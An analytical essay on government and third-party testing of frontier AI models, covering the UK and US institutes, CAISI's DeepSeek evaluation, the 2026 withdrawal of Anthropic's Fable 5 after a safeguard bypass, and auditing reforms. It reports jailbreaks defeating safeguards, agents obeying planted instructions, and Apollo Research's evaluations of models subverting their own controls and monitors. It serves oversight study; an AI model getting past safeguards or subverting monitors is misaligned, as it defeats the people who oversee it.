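Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some AI models before release, but neither can block a release the way the US Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market. In June 2026, other US officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, soon after government testers from both countries had tried to break the safeguards on one of them. The officials kept most of their reasons secret, so it is hard to tell how dangerous they thought the models were.

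### Powers, access and publication

Britain's institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has over 100 technical staff. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Both rely on companies to volunteer their models. Anthropic and OpenAI have volunteered theirs in the US since 2024, and other leading developers joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that is wary of AI regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the two companies' agreements with NIST did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

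The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger legal backing. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them assess models, because the office also promotes the use of AI in Europe.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | European AI Office |
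|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Test frontier models for serious security risks | Test models and serve as industry's main contact in government | Enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | The Commission can demand it |
| Power over releases | None | None | The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Penalties | None | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
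| Publication | Its own findings, within its agreements with developers | Its own findings, within its agreements with developers | Must protect trade secrets |

In June, the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that would give the American centre a basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. This would be its third name in about three years.

### Safety becomes security

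Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ten days after announcing the change, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud (Kyle, 2025). He said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, according to UKAuthority.

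Critics thought the work would change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Kyle's department had ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, feared this would leave many harms unaddressed. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, was more worried about the institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

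That June, the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, according to CIO Dive. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, and would investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

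Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, was pleased that the institute had kept its core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

A tester's focus on "demonstrable" risks may matter more than its name. Robert Lund reversed his advice on the Challenger launch after the burden of proof shifted to the people who wanted to wait. Similarly, a tester that looks only for demonstrable risks may have little to report about loss of human control, because nobody has a settled test for it. Readers could mistake the lack of findings for confidence that the risk is low. However, a narrower mission changes what testers examine and may not change what they believe. Neither government has published its testers'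 estimates of any risk from before and after the change.

### When the tests differ

Governments and developers have tested several of the same models, but their published findings are hard to compare.

| Model | Government testers | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 (2024) | Solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best other model tested | Solved 46% of school-level challenges and 13% of university and professional ones; cybersecurity risk "low" |
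| Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Publicly known tricks defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases | The company's existing level of protection was appropriate |
| DeepSeek's R1 (2025) | Much easier to misuse than American models | Safety "moderate", comparable to an older OpenAI model |

The US institute and OpenAI used different challenges, so the institute's 45% for o1 is not necessarily a worse result than OpenAI's 13%. OpenAI gave o1 a risk rating, while the British and American institutes, in a joint report, compared it with other models and called their findings preliminary. OpenAI therefore sounded more certain, but its rating did not contradict the institutes, which had not stated a level of risk.

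The two findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet can also both be right, because the government testers measured how well the safeguards worked, while Anthropic judged whether the model needed better ones. If a model is too weak to help much with a catastrophe, breaking its safeguards does little harm. Anthropic's judgement depends on a decision threshold as well as on the facts.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

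National interest could affect a government tester even if no company influences it. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so CAISI could download the models and test them without DeepSeek's help.

DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on it were also 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to obey hostile instructions planted in material they were given.

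DeepSeek sounded much less worried. In a *Nature* paper the same month, its researchers rated R1's safety as moderate, similar to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and judged the model safer with the company's separate risk controls on. CAISI had tested a later version of R1 without those controls and compared it with newer American models such as GPT-5. These differences could explain much of the gap in tone.

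CAISI's choice of tests is easier to criticise than its scores. The Trump administration had told CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading ones about four times as often as American models did. It ran no matching test for misleading claims by the US government. Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, who releases open models, called the evaluation a political attack in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) and pointed out that CAISI had found no hidden backdoors or spyware.

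Hartford's objection does not undermine the jailbreak results, which other researchers can check because the weights are public. METR, which has no national mandate, also found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were roughly as capable as the leading models of late 2024. National interest probably influenced CAISI's choice of questions and Lutnick's description of the answers more than it influenced the measurements. Testing more open models from Europe or the US would help show whether the weak safeguards were specific to DeepSeek or common among open models.

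### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the most important judgement to an intelligence agency instead of CAISI. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.

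The White House weakened the plan before Trump signed it. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over fears that the order would make American companies less competitive, and that it cut the review period from the 90 days first proposed. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks and that major developers might decline to take part.

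The order also barred the use of that part to create a mandatory licence. Just Security, a law and policy website, argued that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create such a licence lawfully anyway. Ten days later, officials used export control law to make a company withdraw its models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for selected partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to play the problem down.

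On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, according to Fortune (2026).

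Officials and Anthropic also drew different conclusions from Amazon's report. Fortune reported that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cited a Politico story in which officials felt they had "proof" of a national security concern. Anthropic gave its view in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and, on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

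| | Anthropic | US officials |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass revealed | Routine defensive work that weaker models could also do | Dangerous hacking abilities |
| Strength of the safeguards | Nobody had found a jailbreak that worked broadly | Amazon's report was enough to justify action |
| Right response | Keep the model available and improve its safeguards | Fix the model at once or withdraw it |

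Anthropic backed its view with a test in which several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same.

This is good evidence that the particular bypass gave attackers little they did not already have, but weaker evidence about whether someone could extend it to Fable's more dangerous abilities. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of those abilities. The company and the officials may therefore have agreed about what Amazon had found but disagreed about what it implied for other attacks.

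Anthropic's first statement was also more reassuring than its second. On 12 June the company described a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor vulnerabilities, but did not mention any exploit code. It may not yet have known about the code, or may have thought it unimportant. Readers who relied on the first statement would not have learned of the exploit code, which was the detail most likely to worry officials.

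Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in reporting a favourable opinion.

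The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June. Users regained access to Fable the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models. Officials may have lifted the controls because they changed their minds about the danger or because they got the concessions they wanted.

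Politics is another possible explanation. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the withdrawal arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. It also says it is hard to tell whether officials acted out of concern about safety or dislike of the company. The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, suspects retaliation but concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

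### A secret framework

Officials have given conflicting accounts of whether they approve models. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a green light to release GPT-5.6 widely, after asking it to begin with a limited preview. Later that month a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

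The voluntary framework that the June order called for is the document most likely to resolve this. The White House finished it around the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, including China's Kimi K3 and Qwen. If that is correct, Washington reviews some American models more closely than Chinese ones that anyone can download.

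The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

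In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them as the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft executive order that the government cited as its record of the framework's legal authority, and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners may use a model before its release. The government's reasons for withholding them included national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of presidential and legal advice.

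Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published hacking test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it, and a list of partners could reveal companies' customers. The government seems to have less reason to withhold the entire text of a framework that companies are meant to follow.

Publishing all 60 pages might still reveal little about officials' confidence. Protect Democracy asked for the rules, the partners, the legal authority and the terms for joining a government clearinghouse on software vulnerabilities. None of the records, as the government describes them, is an assessment of how dangerous a particular model was.

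### What a secret decision reveals

Outsiders can learn something from a withdrawal even if they never see the reasons, but how much depends on how readily officials would withdraw a safe model. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that officials would withdraw it 90% of the time if it did. If they would also withdraw a safe model 5% of the time, then after a withdrawal the chance of a dangerous flaw is

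0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67%.

If officials would withdraw a safe model 30% of the time, because they are very cautious or dislike the company, the chance that a withdrawn model is unsafe is only 25%. Outsiders see the withdrawal but not how readily officials would withdraw a safe model. They could therefore reasonably find the withdrawal of Fable alarming if they trust the administration, or learn little from it if they suspect a grudge.

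The models' return is just as ambiguous. Suppose officials would withdraw a model if they put the chance of serious harm above 5%. They might have put it at 8% on 12 June and lowered it to 3% after Anthropic improved its safeguards. Or they might have kept their estimate at 8% but raised their threshold to 10% after customers complained and Anthropic made promises. Either would explain why Fable was back on sale on 1 July, but only the first involves a change in belief.

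Before each classified test, officials could record their private estimate of the chance that the model will pass a particular threshold. The government could release the estimates and results years later, when the models are obsolete and the secrets are less sensitive. Researchers could then check whether officials were well calibrated about hacking ability, though not about catastrophes.

### Pressures on the testers

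Government assessors face strong pressures towards both caution and leniency. In June, officials acted within hours of calling Anthropic about a fairly narrow bypass. Either fear of being blamed for a disaster or a sincere expectation of an attack could explain their speed.

Governments also want their AI industries to grow. The White House shortened its own review period for the sake of competitiveness. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement on the institute's new name, begins with the government's plan to build one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation. DSIT (2025), the department that runs the institute, used the same press release to announce the name and a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the government tests, on using AI in public services.

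The government testers that rely on voluntary access have much the same problem as METR. A developer that resents a harsh British report could provide its next model later, or for less time. The withdrawal of Fable changed this in the US, because companies now have reason to fear the consequences of refusing to cooperate. The secretary who runs CAISI's department controls that threat, not CAISI itself. This may improve CAISI's access while making it harder for its scientists to publish a finding that contradicts the secretary.

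Access can also make government testers dependent on a developer's staff and computing power. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators during tests and to provide computing power for government research. Its engineers know how to get its models to perform at their best, so their help should improve the tests. But they may also pass on their own view of which results matter, much as an outside evaluator can absorb a company's assumptions by working in its offices.

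Testers and developers hire from the same small group of experts. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, previously worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who ran AI safety work at the American institute before it became CAISI, had also worked at OpenAI. These experts understand the models better than most officials could, but they may have friends at the companies or hope to return to them. In American bank supervision, examiners were stricter in states where they more often moved into finance, so an expert's career is a poor guide to which way they might be biased.

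Nobody has measured whether, or by how much, fear of blame raises government AI assessors' estimates of risk or pressure to promote industry lowers them. Nor has anyone measured whether assessors who used to work for a developer judge its models differently from their colleagues.

When Britain and the US both test the same model, they could begin to find out whether nationality affects testers' confidence. Before the two teams talk, each tester could privately estimate the chance that a jailbreak will defeat the safeguards within a fixed number of hours. The teams could then exchange their raw results and estimate again. Any remaining gap between the teams could not come from different test results, though it might reflect whom each government hires. Comparing testers who once worked for the model's developer with those who did not would help separate the effect of nationality from that of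 past employment.

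## Proposals for choosing, paying and checking AI auditors

Most outside assessments of frontier models come from organisations that the developer has agreed to work with, and the developer's choice of assessor can make a model look safer even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a developer can choose among five auditors who would sincerely put the risk from its model at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5%. The public sees an estimate of 1% if the developer picks the auditor with the lowest estimate, but 3% on average if someone else picks an auditor at random.

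The developer doesn't need to know the estimates in advance. Suppose it starts with a random auditor, drops any auditor whose estimate is above 2%, and then tries one of the others. The average published estimate falls from 3% in the first year to 2.25% in the second and eventually settles at 1.5%, though no auditor has lied or become more lenient. The developer may not have intended this result if it just found the more worried auditors harder to work with.

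Random choice removes this bias, but a single estimate still depends on which auditor is picked. The public would see the 1% estimate one time in five. If the auditor who gives that estimate also understands the model best, choosing at random makes the published figure less accurate.

Four proposals for reform would change how developers choose, pay or drop their assessors.

| Proposal | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who can drop the assessor | What becomes public |
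|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer, from a government-approved list | Usually the developer | The developer, or the government by withdrawing the licence | Varies; the main federal bill sends reports to officials |
| Mandatory liability insurance | The developer, among willing insurers | The developer, through premiums | Either side, when the policy ends | Not settled |
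| Accredited frontier AI auditors | The developer, on standard terms | Not settled | The developer, or an accrediting body | A summary or redacted report |
| Several evaluators embedded in each company | The developer | Not settled, but pay can't depend on findings | The developer, but not in retaliation | Findings and evidence, after limited redaction |

### Private verifiers that compete for developers

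Under the system that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets", the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must pay one of these regulators to oversee them. Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. They say competing private regulators could update their standards faster. One contributor to *Regulatory Markets*, a paper on the idea, works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

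Hadfield and Andrew Freedman argued for the idea in Fortune (2026), pointing out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But those companies do pay their auditors, and the trouble in accounting began with that arrangement. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has drafted model legislation for private verifiers.

Several legislatures have taken up the idea, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed "independent verification organisations" to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, so a developer there could face almost the same choice as in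 the example. The verifiers' certificates would help a developer defend itself in court. A California bill that would have given certified developers stronger protection from lawsuits failed this year.

LawAI objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers that certify them. A verifier that wanted more business would have a reason to be lenient. Legal protection for certified developers makes this worse, because it gives them more to gain from finding a verifier who will grant the certificate.

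Licensing could reduce the bias that arises when developers choose the auditor with the lowest risk estimate. If the government refused a licence to the auditor who says 1%, the developer would have to settle for the one who says 2%. To remove the whole bias, the government would also have to exclude the 2% auditor, leaving 3% as the lowest estimate. But officials would need to know that 1% and 2% were too low, and supporters of private auditing favour it because officials lack that expertise. For common harms, the government could wait and see which auditors' clients caused the most damage, but catastrophes are too rare for this to work.

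Fathom has partly accepted this. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, and that a competitive market fits the voluntary part more naturally. That leaves open who should choose the verifier for catastrophic risks.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

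LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose money. Suppose the five auditors were insurers, each offering $10 billion of cover for a yearly premium equal to the claims it expected. Their quotes would range from $100 million to $500 million, and the developer would take the lowest. If the true risk were 3% a year, the winning insurer would collect $100 million a year against expected claims of $300 million.

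Developers can still favour optimistic insurers, but an insurer that underestimates the risk stands to lose money. Experienced insurers know that whoever wins a contract has probably underestimated the risk, so they charge extra to allow for it. An auditor paid a flat fee does not have this financial reason to correct for optimism.

The penalty may come too late for anyone to learn much from it. At a risk of 3% a year, there is a 74% chance that ten years will pass without a claim. By then the optimistic insurer would have collected $1 billion in premiums, and its more careful competitors might have left the market.

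An insurer also can't lose more than the policy covers. If a catastrophe caused $1 trillion of damage, a $10 billion policy would cover 1% of it, and the premium would reflect only that part. Trout (2024) proposes that developers of models above a certain size pay the government a fee for each training run, in return for cover against disasters. The fee would depend on effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in methods). Developers couldn't lower the fee by finding a friendlier assessor, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for a run of the same size.

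Insurance can increase harm, because people who are protected from losses may take more risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that researchers have documented both cases where insurers reduced harm overall and cases where they failed to, so the evidence from other industries doesn't settle what would happen in AI.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers moving to exclude AI from their policies. Insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are, so CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents. It also wants Congress to prepare a government backstop for losses too large for private insurers. A backstop would make cover easier to sell, but it would also weaken the incentive that LawAI wants to create, since taxpayers would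 bear the largest losses.

Dattani (2026) suggests in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that frontier developers put their own money into a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. If five members split a $10 billion loss equally, each would pay $2 billion, so each would have a strong reason to object when a competitor cut corners. They would have much less reason to object to an optimistic assumption that all five held.

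Some supporters of insurance have a stake in it. Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, and Trout is also affiliated with it. They may well be right, but their confidence in insurance, like a developer's confidence in its models, may reflect their stake. LawAI has also published a piece in which one of the start-up's employees asks whether insurers will reduce harm or merely use legal manoeuvres to shield their customers.

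### Levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, meant to show how much an audit can prove. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

The best current practice reaches only the first level, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon by giving auditors more non-public information and letting them assess the whole company instead of individual models. The top two levels are not yet feasible. On this scale, no current audit can rule out serious deception by the developer.

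The levels would help readers avoid trusting a shallow audit too much, but they would not make the auditor less biased, so the proposal relies on other safeguards for that. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. A new body would check the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse.

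Cooling-off periods are meant to stop auditors from going easy on companies that might later hire them. But they might also keep out capable people, and job prospects did not seem to make American bank examiners lenient. A body that checks auditors looks more useful, provided it repeats some of their work. If it only reads their reports, it could miss invented readings like those Gujarat's pollution board received for years.

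Brundage and colleagues call for urgent study of ways to pay auditors without making them depend on their clients, but do not choose one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that the problem is worse for small organisations. An assessor with three clients, each paying a third of its costs, has a strong reason not to offend any of them. A central fund would help only if the developers who paid into it could not decide how to spend it.

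### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and the heads of several organisations that might do the evaluating.

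The letter sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company and keep editorial control. Each company should use several evaluators with different expertise and views. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. They should be protected from retaliation, including loss of funding after an unflattering result. They should have the same access as senior employees who do similar work.

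The signatories make two requests that go further than most current agreements. They want companies to encourage evaluators to publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees, and to let evaluators speak directly to the company's board. Direct access to the board could prevent a failure like the one on the night before the Challenger launch, when the engineers' objections never reached senior officials. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, similarly recommends clear ways to escalate a concern, along with continuous assessment and detailed reports at least every three months.

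The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, as an example of conditions that companies and evaluators could adopt. METR used the standard for its report on four companies, and Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio have also adopted it. Its checklist covers whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman argues that this question is too narrow and gives examples. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one member of its team was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No". Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention this. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for instance, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.

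METR disclosed the job talks, so readers could take them into account. But readers had to guess how much the talks mattered, and in Cain's experiments people did not discount biased advice enough. A stricter rule would have removed the person in those talks from the team.

Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding but does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator in that position could have reasons to please both companies, and a checklist about employees' jobs would not show any of this. Goodfire's refusal to sell does suggest that money isn't its only concern.

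An evaluator's incentive to soften its findings to keep future access is harder to deal with. Protection from retaliation would stop a company from expelling an evaluator over a harsh finding, but the company could still decline to invite it back and give some other reason. A fixed term that nobody could renew or cut short would remove this incentive, but an experienced evaluator would leave each time a term ended.

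Bak-Coleman published these criticisms of AEF-1 only on 3 December. The Forum had already acknowledged in its letter that its list is not comprehensive and that "far more work will be necessary". That is a fair answer to the charge that the conditions have gaps, but the gaps remain.

### Testing particular claims

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in. Access produces evidence only when evaluators check something that would probably turn out differently if the developer's claim were false. Reading thousands of documents that a safe and a dangerous company would both have written doesn't help evaluators tell which kind of company they are evaluating.

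Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone claims, what they tested, and why the test supports the claim. For example, solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shows that a model can solve such problems, but not that it reasons like an expert mathematician in general.

Many developers' claims fail the first of these questions. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 12 companies and other model creators, using only the information published with each claim. Outsiders could directly verify 21%, or about 13 of them. Ambiguous wording was one of the main obstacles. Evaluators inside a company could check more claims, but not those with no definite meaning.

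Apollo Research has designed its assessments around this problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators set out to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that it thinks any frontier developer must be able to make about subversion, which means a model undermining the methods that keep it or its successors under control:

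- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- Monitors would detect any reasoning about it.

Apollo is now examining these claims at OpenAI. It plans one report on training and another on tests, internal use and detection. Both will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

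Agreeing on the claims beforehand makes it harder for either side to reinterpret a disappointing result. Using the same four claims for every developer also prevents a company from offering only claims it expects to pass. But the method can't show that these are the right four. A model that never subverts anyone could still cause a disaster by helping a criminal or making an ordinary mistake.

The claim that a model never attempted subversion is also much easier to disprove than to verify. Suppose Apollo checks a random sample of 30,000 sessions and finds no attempt. It can then be 95% confident that the true rate of attempts is below about 1 in 10,000. If OpenAI's staff and agents have run ten million sessions, there could still have been as many as 1,000 attempts. This assumes that Apollo would recognise every attempt it saw.

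### Thresholds and estimates written down in advance

Even a well-chosen assessor with a clear claim to test can be sincerely biased. Several procedures are meant to protect the assessor's judgement from this bias. None appears to have been tried on AI assessors in a controlled experiment, though researchers have tested some of them, or similar ones, elsewhere.

One proposal is to fix the thresholds before any results arrive. AI developers already do this to some extent. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, developers' safety frameworks specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons.

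Fixing a threshold in advance stops a developer from seeing its model score 60% and then deciding that 60% is acceptable. This is less effective if the wording is vague or the developer can revise it. Anthropic changed its definition of dramatically accelerated research between its February and August reports, and people disagreed about what the new version meant. Anthropic might have had good reasons, but for a threshold to be binding, an outside body would need to keep a record of the original wording and approve any change before seeing the results.

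Reviewers could also write down their own estimates before seeing the developer's. In the experiment on business valuers, each extra euro in the valuation under review raised the participants' own estimates by about half a euro, though some of that adjustment was reasonable.

Suppose AI evaluators reacted in the same way. Two evaluators who would have estimated a risk at 2% and 4% first read the developer's report, which gives an estimate of 1%. Each moves halfway towards that figure, to 1.5% and 2.5%. Their average has fallen from 3% to 2% and the gap between them has halved, so readers see two independent evaluators who seem to agree with each other and nearly agree with the developer.

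To prevent this, the developer could first hand over its data and test results without its conclusions. The reviewers would write down a probability before reading the developer's argument and another afterward. Publishing both would show how much the argument changed their estimate. A change is not necessarily a mistake, because developers often have good explanations. Several of METR's objections to Anthropic's first report were resolved once Anthropic answered them.

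The valuers' experiment measured the problem but didn't test this remedy, because everyone in it saw some figure. The motorcycle experiment came closer to testing it. Students who wrote down their guesses before learning which side they were on later settled more easily. AI evaluators can't forget whom they work for, but a colleague could remove the company's name from a file before the evaluators read it.

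### Disagreement, opposition and scores

If several evaluators worked on the same question, it would be harder for a developer to profit from choosing a lenient one. If all five auditors in the example published their estimates, the public would see a range from 1% to 5% and could ask the auditors why they differed. At American banks, gaps between federal and state ratings gave some warning of later trouble.

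OpenAI's four embedded evaluators mostly examine different things, which gives the company more expertise but makes useful disagreement less likely. The Forum also asks in its letter for evaluators across a range of risk areas, but a company could meet that condition without having any two evaluators answer the same question. At least two should assess the most important claims separately and write down their conclusions before discussing them.

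When everyone agrees, an organisation can assign someone to argue the opposite case. Anthropic's internal critics of its first risk report had roughly this job. The closest equivalent tested in research on litigants was asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case, which helped students but not practising lawyers. In some laboratory experiments on devil's advocates, a person who sincerely disagreed prompted more original thinking than someone assigned to disagree.

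In the debating competitions, participants who had prepared one side for 15 minutes began to believe it, so an employee told to argue that a model is dangerous might become sincerely more worried. That could usefully offset the confidence of colleagues who had spent months arguing that the model was safe. But the same employee should not then act as the neutral judge, and a company that always chose the same person to argue for danger might learn to ignore them.

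Scoring short-term predictions is the proposal with the best record outside AI. Forecasting competitions have scored many thousands of predictions and found that some people are reliably better forecasters than others. If AI assessors predicted test results or security incidents, they would know that someone would check their predictions, which would discourage both deliberate slanting and careless overconfidence.

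Scores based on only a few predictions are unreliable, so a regulator who used them to decide which assessors to rehire would often reward luck. Suppose an assessor gives a 70% chance to each of 20 events whose true probability is 70%, while an overconfident colleague gives each 90%. The quadratic penalty averages 0.21 per prediction for the assessor and 0.25 for the colleague. After 20 predictions, the colleague would still have the better score about 11% of the time and tie about 13% of the time.

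The predictions would also need to cover all of an evaluator's staff and clients. Otherwise it could advertise its best forecaster and assign someone else to the work.

### What independence costs

The people with the fewest ties to a developer often know the least about its models. Suppose an embedded specialist's estimates are one percentage point too low on average and vary randomly by about one point. An independent generalist's estimates are unbiased but vary by about two points. The specialist's typical error is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, compared with 2 for the generalist, so someone who must rely on a single assessor would do better with the specialist despite the bias.

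Using more assessors reverses this, because averaging reduces random error but not shared bias. The typical error falls to 1 point with four independent generalists, but only to about 1.1 with four specialists who share the same bias. Excluding everyone with ties to the industry therefore makes more sense where a developer uses several evaluators, but few organisations can do this work, and strict rules would leave even fewer.

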